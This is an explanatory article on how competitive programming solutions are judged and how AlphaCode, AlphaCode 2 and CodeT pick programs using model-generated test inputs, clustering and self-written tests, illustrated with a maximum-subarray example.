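# Checking competitive programming solutions by running tests, and AlphaCode's self-generated test inputs

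## How is a contest program judged, and what can a test show?

In competitive programming, contestants have a few hours to solve a set of written problems by writing short programs. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests and returns a verdict. The best-known events are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils. The website Codeforces holds weekly rounds with tens of thousands of entrants.

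Language models can also write such programs, producing thousands for a single problem. Contests limit or penalise wrong submissions, so a system that uses these models needs some way to choose which programs to submit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system that chose partly by using test inputs from a second model. Those inputs had no expected outputs, so AlphaCode used them to group programs that behaved alike, not to mark programs right or wrong. Later systems also generated the expected outputs. Checking programs with tests, reference programs or judgements that the model made itself is called self-verification. It is measured against the official judge, which consists of the contest's hidden tests, its time and memory limits, and its rule for accepting an output.

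### From statement to verdict

A problem statement usually wraps a computational task in a story. It gives the input and output formats, the largest input a program must handle, the time and memory limits, and one or more example tests, which are input-output pairs that every contestant can see. Backspace, a medium-difficulty Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reprint, has limits of 2 seconds and 256 megabytes. Limits like these often rule out the obvious method, so a contestant needs an algorithm that is fast as well as correct.

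Contestants try their programs on the example tests, then submit them to be judged on hidden tests. Under NERC's *Contest Rules*, which govern the ICPC's Northern Eurasia finals, every team faces the same secret set, and the judge accepts a program only if it answers every test correctly. The time limit applies to each test separately. The example tests come first in the set, so a program that fails them is rejected immediately. If a program fails, the team learns the number of the test and the type of error, usually a crash, a wrong answer, or too much time or memory.

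Contests differ in how they penalize or limit submissions. The ICPC World Finals ranks teams by problems solved, then by total time. Each rejected program adds 20 minutes to the time for that problem if the team eventually solves it, so a team that succeeds after 60 minutes and two wrong answers records 100 minutes. Programs that fail to compile carry no penalty. The 2026 IOI rules instead allow at most 50 submissions per problem and, for most of the contest, no more than one a minute. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks worth part of the points. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and the contestant keeps the best score per subtask across all submissions. Contestants see the kind of failure and a test number, but never the test data.

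Codeforces contest rules account for the fact that a program can pass some tests and still be incorrect. According to a guide to the site's rounds by the user djm03178, a program that passes a first batch of tests earns only provisional points, and the site reruns it on the full set after the round. Before then, rivals can "hack" the program by constructing an input on which it fails, earning 100 points for each successful hack.

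### A running example

A small problem can illustrate most of what can go right and wrong with tests. Given a list of 1 to 200,000 integers, a program must print the largest sum of any contiguous block of one or more numbers. The time limit is 2 seconds. The only example test has the input [1, -2, 3] and the output 3.

The first candidate, the linear program, goes through the list `a` once. At each number it keeps the best sum of a block that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the best sum of a block ending just before it.

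```
here = best = a[0]
for x in a[1:]:
    here = max(x, here + x)
    best = max(best, here)
print(best)
```

The empty-block program looks almost the same. It starts from 0 and resets the running sum to 0 whenever it turns negative, which allows a block with no numbers.

```
here = best = 0
for x in a:
    here = max(0, here + x)
    best = max(best, here)
print(best)
```

For [-5, -2] the possible blocks have sums -5, -2 and -7, so the right answer is -2. The empty-block program prints 0.

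The third candidate, the quadratic program, tries every starting point and extends the block one number at a time.

```
best = a[0]
for i in range(len(a)):
    total = 0
    for j in range(i, len(a)):
        total = total + a[j]
        best = max(best, total)
print(best)
```

Its answers are always right, but a list of length $m$ has $m(m+1)/2$ blocks, so the program takes about 20 billion steps on 200,000 numbers. Even at a billion steps a second, it would need about 20 seconds, ten times the limit.

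All three programs pass the example test. The linear program's running value goes 1, -1, 3 and the empty-block program's goes 1, 0, 3, so both finish with a best of 3. The quadratic program compares the six sums 1, -1, 2, -2, 1 and 3 and also prints 3. Telling the candidates apart takes two more tests.

| Input | Right answer | Linear | Empty-block | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, -2, 3] | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
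| [-5, -2] | -2 | -2 | 0 (wrong) | -2 |
| 200,000 numbers, some positive | the largest block sum | right | right | right, but over the time limit |

The official judge would accept only the linear program. Running many random tests would be a poor way to find the empty-block error, because the program with that error fails only when every number in the list is negative. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a random list of ten numbers is all negative about once in a thousand tries, and a random list of full size is almost never all negative.

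### What a test can refute

A test consists of an input and an expected output. The expected output is the simplest kind of test oracle, which is anything that decides whether a program's output on a given input is correct. Inputs are easy to produce, but oracles often are not. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what evidence one could give for the verdict of any oracle that a language model supplies. For [-5, -2], one can give the three sums. A full-size list has 20 billion blocks, too many to add up by hand, so one has to rely on another program, and the verdict is then no more reliable than that program.

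A correct program must give an acceptable output, within the limits, on every input that the statement permits. One wrong output on a permitted input is enough to refute a program, however many other tests it passes, while passing a thousand tests shows only that the program handles those thousand inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has $2^{54}$ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The running example has far more possible inputs. Even if every number were 1 or -1, there would be $2^{200{,}000}$ lists of full length, a number with more than 60,000 digits. Dijkstra's remedy, which contest judges do not attempt, was to reason about the program's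 structure instead of treating it as a black box.

A failed test shows that a program is wrong only if the test itself is valid. For tests that a model generates, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation under the Oracle*, state two conditions: the problem must permit the input, and the expected output must be correct. If either condition is broken, a correct program can fail and an incorrect one can pass. For example, if the input is [-5, -2] and the expected output is wrongly given as 0, the empty-block program passes and both correct programs fail. The same happens if the input is the empty list, which the statement forbids, and the expected output is again 0. The linear and quadratic programs crash because the list has no first number, while the empty-block program prints 0 and passes.

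Models that write complete tests get the expected output wrong more often than the input. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests for several sets of programming problems, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, about 80% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output and about 20% had a flawed input. Liang and colleagues checked the expected outputs of two small models on 114 problems, using only inputs for which three accepted programs gave the same answer. The models' outputs matched that answer 28% and 50% of the time. Stronger models will do better, but it makes sense that outputs are harder to get right than inputs, because working out the largest block sum of a list means solving the problem, while writing down the list is easy.

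Contest organisers divide the labour of making tests among several programs:

- A test generator is a program that produces test inputs for a problem, such as random lists or lists of negative numbers.
- A validator is a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated constraints, so here it would reject the empty list.
- A reference solution is a program that the organisers trust to be correct and run to obtain the expected outputs.
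- A checker is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable, and a problem needs one where several answers are right, as they would be here if the task were to print the position of the best block and two blocks tied.

Mistakes get through even with all of these. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CodeContests+* that one problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test. Under the IOI rules, if test data is incorrect, the committee will try to repair it and regrade every submission. The rules make an official verdict final, but it doesn't prove that a program is correct, because an accepted program may still contain an error that no hidden test exposes.

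### Two kinds of error, and a third

A set of tests can misjudge a program in two ways. A false positive is an incorrect program that the tests accept, such as the empty-block program on the example test. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject, such as the linear program on [-5, -2] with the expected answer 0. Contest problems can also have slow positives, which are programs that give correct outputs and pass the tests but would exceed the official time or memory limit. The quadratic program is a slow positive for any set of tests that contains only short lists.

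Slow positives are easy to overlook, but they can outnumber the wrong programs that pass. Li and colleagues inspected 50 programs, one for each of 50 problems, that had passed all the tests in their CodeContests dataset. They found that 4% were wrong and 46% were either wrong or too slow.

Wang and colleagues compare sets of tests by treating each one as a classifier and running it on programs whose official verdicts they know. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that they reject. False negatives lower the true positive rate, and false positives lower the true negative rate. If the labels come from the official judge, a program that is merely too slow counts as incorrect, so slow positives also lower the true negative rate.

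On the three candidates above, the example test alone has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, because it accepts all three. Adding [-5, -2] with the answer -2 raises the true negative rate to one half, and adding a full-size list and enforcing the time limit raises it to 1. Neither rate means much alone. A test that required the output 7 for [1, -2, 3] would reject every incorrect program, but also every correct one. Liang and colleagues object for the same reason to reporting only how many faulty programs a set of tests catches.

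### pass@k and the perfect selector

These rates describe tests, whereas results for a system that writes many programs are reported as the share of problems it solves, which depends heavily on how many programs it may submit. pass@k is the share solved when the system samples k programs and may submit all of them. n@k is the share solved when it samples k programs but may submit only n, so pass@k equals k@k. Li and colleagues used 10@k to model a contest, and the system could choose its submissions using only information available to a contestant, which includes the example tests but not the hidden ones.

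Measuring pass@k from just k programs per problem gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number N, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the N include none of the passing ones. One minus this fraction, averaged over all problems, is the estimate of pass@k. For the three candidates above, N is 3 and c is 1, so one minus the fraction is 1/3 for k = 1, 2/3 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

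Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the result of submitting only the best of k programs, chosen by someone who already knows the tests. If the judge would accept any of the k programs, this perfect selector submits one of those and solves the problem in a single attempt. If the judge would accept none, no selector can help. n@k therefore cannot exceed pass@k for any n. Submitting one program at random scores pass@1. In the running example, a selector with only the example test does no better than random, because all three candidates pass and its chance of submitting the linear program is 1/3. Adding the test [-5, -2] raises that chance to 1/2. The perfect selector is perfect only relative to the tests used for scoring, so if those tests accept incorrect programs (false positives), pass@k counts the problems as solved.

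A model can solve far more problems when any of its many programs may count than when it submits only one. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 small hand-written Python problems. It solved 37.7% with one program per problem, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 programs was correct. When it submitted only the program to which it had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, closing about a sixth of the gap.

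*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the same gap under contest rules. OpenAI's system entered the 2024 IOI and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, with the usual limit of 50 submissions. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 of 600 points on average, and the system's own selection scored 213. Submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362.14, just over the threshold for a gold medal. Because the best score on each subtask counts, one well-chosen submission per subtask would have earned the same 362.14 points within the limit. The system's selection therefore recovered 57 of the roughly 206 points between random picking and a perfect choice.

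## How did AlphaCode pick ten programs out of a million?

AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted at most ten. It first dropped every program that failed the example tests. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on new test inputs and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this procedure as a replacement for the trial and error that contestants go through before they submit. DeepMind announced the system in February 2022 and published it in *Science* that December. Later systems still group programs in much the same way.

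### Sampling and filtering

AlphaCode generated the programs using language models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters. DeepMind trained these models first on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human submissions. Each submission was labeled correct or incorrect. For new problems, DeepMind always prompted the models for a correct program.

A million samples help little if most are nearly identical, so Li and colleagues varied the prompts. They asked for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and added a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", to each prompt. Contestants don't know a new problem's real tags, but random tags worked about as well. With about a thousand samples per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of problems when every sample had fresh random tags and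 13.3% when every sample had the real ones. Reusing one random set of tags for all samples of a problem lowered the solve rate to 11.9%, which suggests that the tags helped mainly by making the programs more varied.

AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests. On average, only 0.73% of the 41-billion-parameter model's programs passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. The pass rate varied widely between problems, and was clearly above zero for only a little over a third of the 117 validation problems. At least one program passed on 92% of the problems, but none of the million passed on the other nine.

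Passing the example tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. In the running example, a program that adds up the whole list prints 2 instead of 3 for [1, -2, 3], so the filter drops it. A program that prints the largest number in the list prints 3 and passes, as do the linear, empty-block and quadratic programs. The filter is weaker still when a problem has few possible answers. The example test for Backspace has four yes-or-no questions, so a program that answered at random would pass one time in 16.

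Even so, AlphaCode relied mainly on the filter to select programs. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, estimated that without example tests the system's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants could usually manage without them with a little more effort.

### Ten random picks

The simplest way to continue would be to submit ten of the surviving programs at random. Li and colleagues used this as their baseline, and they estimated its n@k from three counts per problem: the number of programs sampled, $K$, the number that pass the example tests, $e$, and the number that pass all the tests, $s$. Their algorithm simulates a contest in which the system draws only $k$ of the $K$ programs:

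1. Draw $k$ programs at random and count how many pass the example tests.
2. Submit $n$ of those at random, or all of them if there are fewer than $n$.
3. Count the problem as solved if at least one submission is correct.

The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the results over all problems. It needs only the counts, so no program has to run again. Whenever at least $n$ programs survive, the chance of solving the problem is

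$$1 - \frac{\binom{e-s}{n}}{\binom{e}{n}}.$$

This is the pass@k formula from the previous section, applied to the survivors alone. Suppose that 7,300 programs survive and 20 of them are correct. The chance that ten random picks all miss is

$$\frac{7280}{7300} \times \frac{7279}{7299} \times \cdots \times \frac{7271}{7291} \approx 0.973,$$

so the system solves the problem about 2.7% of the time. Ten picks from the unfiltered million would succeed about 0.02% of the time. Filtering therefore improves the odds more than a hundredfold and still leaves them poor. To have an even chance, the system would need about 490 correct programs among the 7,300.

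Because the formula doesn't contain $k$, ten programs chosen at random from the survivors of 100,000 samples are as likely to include a correct one as ten chosen from the survivors of a million. With random selection, drawing more samples helps only when fewer than ten programs would otherwise survive. To benefit more from a large pool, a system has to use the pool itself as evidence about which programs are correct.

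### Test inputs without answers

AlphaCode used a second model to write test inputs from a problem statement. This model had the same architecture as the models that wrote programs and the same initial training on GitHub code. Li and colleagues then trained it on the inputs of example tests, hidden tests and extra tests that they had made by mutating existing ones.

AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs, a method called behavioural clustering. The inputs came without expected outputs, so they were not unit tests, which are small automatic tests that compare a program's result with the right one.

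One purpose of the groups was to avoid submitting equivalent programs. A pool of thousands contains many programs that do the same thing with different code, so if one is wrong, the others are too. In the running example, suppose twelve programs pass the example test and the input model writes two lists.

| Program | Copies | Output for [2, 3] | Output for [-5, -2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 5 | -2 |
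| Quadratic | 2 | 5 | -2 |
| Empty-block | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Largest-number | 2 | 3 | -2 |

The linear and quadratic programs form a group of six, the empty-block programs a group of four, and the largest-number programs a group of two. AlphaCode can't check that 5 and -2 are the right answers, but it submits a program from the largest group first. Two times out of three this is a linear program, and the judge accepts it. If it is quadratic, the judge rejects it as too slow, and the next two submissions, one from each of the other groups, are both wrong. AlphaCode then returns to the group of six and picks one of the five programs it hasn't yet submitted, four of which are linear.

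Short lists can't separate the fast program from the slow one, and AlphaCode's input model probably could not have written a long enough list. The models that wrote programs could produce at most 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If the input model had the same limit, it could not have written a list of 200,000 numbers.

### Why invalid inputs can still help

The input model sometimes generated inputs that broke the problem's constraints. In a full test with an expected answer, such an input can make correct programs fail, as with the empty list and its expected output of 0 in the previous section. The same list is useful for grouping, which only needs programs that work differently to behave differently on the input. The correct linear and quadratic programs crash on the empty list, while the wrong empty-block program prints 0, so the list separates them if the system counts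 a crash as a kind of output.

*Semantic Voting* (2026), a later method, also records timeouts and the type of each error. In Python, the linear program crashes on an empty list with an "IndexError", because it tries to read a first number that doesn't exist. The largest-number program crashes with a "ValueError", because it tries to find the maximum of an empty list. The method would therefore put the two programs in different groups.

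Li and colleagues warn that invalid inputs can also split correct programs into several groups. For example, the linear program could start from a huge negative number instead of the first number in the list. Both versions are correct on every permitted input, but on the empty list one crashes and the other prints the huge negative number.

Li and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a group contains both correct and incorrect programs because no input exposes the difference. In the running example, AlphaCode needs a list with only negative numbers to separate the linear program from the empty-block program. Fifty random lists of ten numbers would include such a list only about 5% of the time. A model trained on real hidden tests may do better than chance, since contest organisers include such cases on purpose. The researchers chose the limits of 50 inputs and 8,192 programs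 by trial on the validation problems, and raising either brought no further gain.

### How much clustering added

Li and colleagues chose ten submissions at random from the programs that passed the example tests, then used clustering to choose them instead, and measured the share of problems solved each way.

| Model | Problems | Samples per problem | Random choice | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
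| 41 billion parameters | validation | 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| 41 billion parameters | test | 100,000 | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | validation | 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | validation | 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion parameters | validation | 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1 billion parameters | validation | 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

For the largest model, the gain is about three problems in each set, out of 117 and 165. The evidence is better for the 1-billion-parameter model, because the researchers trained several copies of it. At a million samples, its 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, at 23.1–24.4% for random choice and 27.5–29.3% for clustering.

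The small model gained nothing from clustering at a thousand samples because only 0.59% of its programs passed the example tests. That left about six per thousand on average, so ten submissions were usually enough to cover them all. Its gain then grew with the number of samples, as expected if clustering benefits more than random choice from a larger pool. The 41-billion-parameter model fits this pattern less well. On the validation problems, clustering helped it most at a thousand samples, raising its score from 16.9% to 21.0%, but on the test problems the gain at that size was only 0.8 percentage points. The clustering results for this model come from a single trained copy, so some of this may be noise.

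Li and colleagues compared clustering with pass@k, which assumes perfect selection, and reported that "a large gap" remained. For the 41-billion-parameter model, pass@k at a million samples can't be above 92%, because no program passed even the example tests on the remaining problems.

### Results on Codeforces

DeepMind also tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. The researchers pooled programs from their 41-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and simulated a live entry, assuming 7,500 of Google's AI chips running for the whole contest. They submitted the chosen programs to the site's own judge after each contest ended.

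With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3%, close to the median contestant. This figure ranges from 48.4% with no time penalty to 77.2% with the largest, depending on how fast one assumes the system would have been. On the problems it solved, AlphaCode needed 2.4 submissions on average. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

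AlphaCode had one advantage over the human contestants on problems that allowed several right answers. The researchers replaced the printed example output with the one that most human solutions gave, so a correct program was less likely to fail the filter for printing a different right answer. This affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one of three runs.

The second and third runs indicate how much the selection depended on luck. Li and colleagues reused the programs from the first run but shuffled them, used new test inputs and removed the cap of ten submissions. On one problem rated 800, the lowest rating on the scale, all ten of AlphaCode's submissions in the first run were wrong. It made 345 wrong submissions before a correct one in the second run, and seven in the third. The original samples, about a million, had included a correct program, but clustering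 had not reliably found it. Without the cap, AlphaCode's average ranking improved to the top 48.8%, with an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

### Why start with the largest group?

Li and colleagues found that going from the largest group to the smallest worked best. They suggested that this is perhaps because correct programs tend to behave the same, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways. Later papers state the idea more firmly. *CodeT* (2022) assumes that two incorrect programs are very unlikely to behave alike by chance, and *UCoder* (2025) uses the slogan "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

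*CoSPlay* (2026) turns the idea into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sampled program is correct. Suppose that on any one input, a wrong program gives any particular output with a probability of at most $\beta$, which is less than 1. If its outputs on different inputs are also independent, the chance that a sampled program is wrong and gives one particular list of outputs on $R$ inputs is at most

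$$(1-\alpha)\,\beta^R.$$

This shrinks as $R$ grows, while the share of correct programs stays at $\alpha$. With enough inputs and enough samples, the largest group is the correct one, even if correct programs are rare. In the earlier case of 20 correct programs among 7,300, nine inputs are enough if $\beta$ is 0.5, but if $\beta$ is 0.9, 56 are needed, slightly more than AlphaCode used.

The weak point is treating wrong outputs as independent guesses. Two programs with the same bug give the same outputs on every input, so adding inputs won't separate them. If 300 of the 7,300 survivors allow an empty block, they will form a group at least 15 times the size of the correct one.

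The programs are likely to share bugs because they come from one model, or a few similar ones, given the same problem statement. A phrase that is easy to miss, such as "one or more numbers", can cause the same bug in many of them. Filtering may make this worse, because the wrong programs that survive have errors that the example tests fail to expose, and these programs are probably less varied than wrong programs in general.

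AlphaCode could submit ten programs, so the correct group only had to be among the ten largest. If 20 of 7,300 programs are correct and fewer than ten wrong groups are larger, AlphaCode solves the problem almost every time, while choosing ten programs at random would solve it 2.7% of the time. But if ten wrong groups have more than 20 programs each, AlphaCode never submits a correct program, and random choice would be slightly better.

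Ranking groups by size can also fail when correct programs print different answers. Suppose the task is to print the position of the best block. For [3, -5, 3], one correct program could print the first position and another the third. The official checker would accept both, but clustering would put them in different groups. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their validation problems had more than one right answer. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls strict grouping "brittle" because valid programs that differ on a single edge case end up in different groups.

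That method instead picks the program that agrees most with all the others, input by input. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) argues for the same approach because many wrong programs are partly right. Suppose only five programs survive in the running example: one linear, two empty-block and two largest-number. On the inputs [2, 3] and [-5, -2], the linear program is alone in its group, so ranking groups by size puts it last. But it matches both empty-block programs on the first list and both largest-number programs on the second, for a total of four matches. Each of the other programs has three matches, two with the other program of its type and one with the linear program. Counting matches therefore selects the correct program. It wouldn't help against a bug shared by most of the pool, because the programs with that bug would have the most matches.

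### AlphaCode 2

In December 2023, Google DeepMind released a successor to AlphaCode. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system based on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model Google launched the same month. The system again generated up to a million programs per problem, now only in C++, and used several differently tuned versions of the model to keep the programs varied. About 5% passed the example tests, leaving an average of 50,000 per problem.

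As before, a separate model wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs by their outputs. It kept only the ten largest groups. It then used a new scoring model, a second version of Gemini Pro trained to estimate the probability that a program is correct, and submitted the highest-scoring program from each group.

A scoring model can in principle distinguish programs that clustering can't. The linear and quadratic programs give identical outputs on short lists, but the nested loops in the quadratic program's code are a clear sign that it will be too slow. But the system kept the ten largest groups regardless of their scores, so the scoring model couldn't pick a correct program from a smaller group.

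Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, with up to ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of them, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The company estimated that it did better than 85% of contestants, up from 46% for the original. When people helped by specifying extra properties to filter on, it scored above the 90th percentile.

Better selection probably explains only part of this improvement. Google DeepMind found that AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match the original system with a million. If 5% of 100 programs pass the example tests, five are left, and the system can submit them all without clustering or scoring them. At that scale, the advantage must come almost entirely from a model that writes better programs. The company didn't report results without the scoring model, so the scoring model's contribution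 at a million samples is unknown.

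## Can a model check programs against answers it wrote itself?

AlphaCode's test inputs could show that two programs behaved differently, but not which one was right. If the model also writes the expected output for each input, every program either passes or fails, and a correct program can score highest even when few others agree with it. But to write the right output, the model has to solve the problem for that input, and it may make the same mistakes it made in its programs. A model that overlooks the phrase "one or more numbers" could write both the empty-block program and a test with 0 as the expected output for [-5, -2], and the program would pass.

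### How accurate are the answers?

The tests that models write are much less accurate on harder problems. In *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, Li and Yuan (2024) asked four models for up to five tests per problem and checked each test by running a correct program on it. They used HumanEval, the 164 small Python problems on which OpenAI had tested Codex-S, and 39 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. GPT-4's tests were right 85% of the time on HumanEval and 58% of the time on LeetCode. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 74% to 39%. Most of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and only a few made the correct program crash or run out of time. GPT-4's inputs seem to have been reasonable, since its LeetCode tests ran 88% of the lines in the correct programs.

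Li and Yuan then split the work into two steps in a method called TestChain. GPT-4 first writes only the inputs. It then works out the answer for each input over up to five rounds, writing short Python snippets and reading the results. For [-5, -2], it could have Python list every block and add up the numbers. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the LeetCode problems from 58% to 72%. Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it can't correct a misreading of the problem. If the model allows the empty block, its Python code will include it, and the answer will still be 0.

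### How CodeT scores programs and tests together

CodeT is a method for choosing a program when many of the tests may be wrong. In *CodeT*, Microsoft researchers used one model to write both the programs and the tests:

1. The model writes many programs for the problem, usually 100.
2. With a different prompt, it writes tests, each with an input and an expected output. For HumanEval, CodeT keeps up to five tests from each of 100 responses.
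3. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.
5. It picks any program from the group with the highest score. If it may submit several programs, it takes one from each of the highest-scoring groups.

CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. If both assumptions hold, a large group of programs that passes many tests is probably correct.

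In the running example, suppose the model writes five tests and gets two of the answers wrong.

| Input | Model's answer | Right answer | Linear and quadratic | Empty-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, -2, 3] | 3 | 3 | pass | pass |
| [2, 2] | 4 | 4 | pass | pass |
| [-5, -2] | -2 | -2 | pass | fail |
| [-1] | 0 (wrong) | -1 | fail | pass |
| [-3, -3] | 0 (wrong) | -3 | fail | pass |

If the pool contains the linear program, the quadratic program and one empty-block program, the first two form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the empty-block program scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks from the correct group, even though the empty-block program passes more tests. No test contains a long list, so CodeT still has an even chance of submitting the quadratic program, which is too slow.

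A second empty-block program raises that group's score to 2 × 4 = 8, so CodeT picks a wrong program. Both assumptions fail in this pool because the two empty-block programs share an error that also appears in the tests for [-1] and [-3, -3].

In their experiments, the researchers used the square root of the number of programs because they considered passing more tests better evidence than having more programs agree. With one empty-block program, the correct group wins narrowly, scoring √2 × 3 ≈ 4.2 against 4.

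### What CodeT gained

With code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model of 2022, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. On CodeContests, it raised the share from 0.7% to 2.1%, using 1,000 programs per problem. Today's models solve far more of these problems, so the figures are now useful mainly for comparing ways to select programs.

The researchers also tried AlphaCode-style clustering. They ran the programs on CodeT's test inputs, ignored the expected outputs, grouped programs whose outputs matched, and ranked the groups by size. With one submission, this solved 55.1% of HumanEval, about 11 percentage points less than CodeT. CodeT did better in all ten one-submission comparisons, which covered five models and two benchmarks. With ten submissions, clustering did better in three of the ten. This makes sense because the expected outputs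 mainly help to choose the top group, and the order matters less when programs from ten groups can be submitted.

Neither programs nor tests were enough on their own to rank the groups. Ranking groups only by the tests they passed solved 58.4% of HumanEval problems. With code-cushman-001, a weaker Codex model, the same ranking solved 29.9%, less than the 33.5% solved by submitting a single program without selection.

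*CodeT* calls a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one generated program passes. A wrong expected answer does harm only when it matches the output of a wrong program. In the running example, the test that expects 0 for [-1] is toxic. If the model had written 7 instead, every program would fail the test, so it would add nothing to any group's score.

CodeT worked better with tests from a stronger model. CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, solved 36.7% of HumanEval when CodeT used tests written by CodeGen and 47.7% when CodeT used tests from code-davinci-002. Code-cushman-001 improved less, from 44.5% to 47.1%. The stronger model's answers were more accurate, and a different model may also be less likely to repeat the errors in the programs. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

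CodeT did not improve results on CodeContests problems once programs had been filtered with one example test. The researchers had removed the example tests from the problem statements, although contestants always see them. In an appendix, they put one example back and dropped every program that failed it. Choosing at random from the survivors solved 9.9% of the problems, while applying CodeT to them solved 9.6%. With ten submissions, the figures were 14.5% and 13.7%. CodeT still helped on the easiest problems in APPS, another collection from coding websites, where it raised the share solved from 43.6% to 49.6%. The researchers attributed the lack of any gain on the harder problems to poor tests.

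### Selection rules as estimates of correctness

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) treats three methods of choosing among sampled programs as ways to estimate the probability that a program is correct. AlphaCode groups programs that behave the same way and ranks the groups by size, so its estimate is the share of samples in a program's group. A simpler method picks the program that passes the largest share of model-written tests. CodeT multiplies the two shares.

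The two probabilities would be equal if the model were what Menet and colleagues call "code-test calibrated". In their experiments with three recent open models, the tests were a better guide than group size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each of 143 quantum programming problems. Choosing a program at random solved 42.0% of the problems, choosing from the largest group solved 47.7%, and choosing the program that passed the largest share of tests solved 54.1%. Group size had been the better guide with code-cushman-001 in 2022, possibly because models were worse at writing tests then.

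Menet and colleagues also argue for partial credit. Suppose two programs agree on half of all possible tests. On ten random tests, they agree on all ten only about once in a thousand tries, so a rule that demands complete agreement almost always records no similarity. A rule that records the share of matches usually gives a figure near one half. They compare the two rules by signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of an estimate divided by its variance. With $m$ sets of tests, the ratio for partial credit is at least $m^2$ times as high. In their experiments, partial credit usually led to better choices, although it ranked programs slightly less accurately than a rule that counted only complete passes.

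Results for one model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, suggest that a lot depends on how accurate the tests are. The tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard use many software libraries, and the LeetCode problems date from July 2024 or later.

| Benchmark | Tests that were right | Random choice | Largest share of tests passed | Perfect choice among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 41% | 27.4% | 35.4% | 46.4% |
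| Quantum programming | 73% | 52.7% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| LeetCode | 74% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.6% |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the tests closed 42% of the gap between random and perfect choice. On the other two benchmarks, where the tests were much more accurate, they closed 69% and 65%. This is what one would expect if wrong answers are the main obstacle, but three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

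All of these estimates describe what the model tends to write. If 80% of its programs wrongly allow an empty block, sampling more programs only gives a more precise estimate of that 80%. Menet and colleagues also note that their results hold relative to the model's learned probabilities.

### When more samples make the choice worse

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proves when two of these rules succeed and fail, assuming that errors are independent. One rule, choosing the program that passes the most tests, is almost certain to succeed if there are enough correct tests. But as the number of wrong programs grows, it becomes almost certain to fail, because eventually one of them passes as many tests as a correct program by luck.

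CodeT scores each behaviour by multiplying how common it is among the programs by the number of tests it passes. If a wrong behaviour scores highest, sampling more programs makes CodeT more likely to choose it. With the five tests above, correct programs pass three and empty-block programs pass four, so correct programs must be more than 4/3 times as common as empty-block programs for CodeT to choose one reliably.

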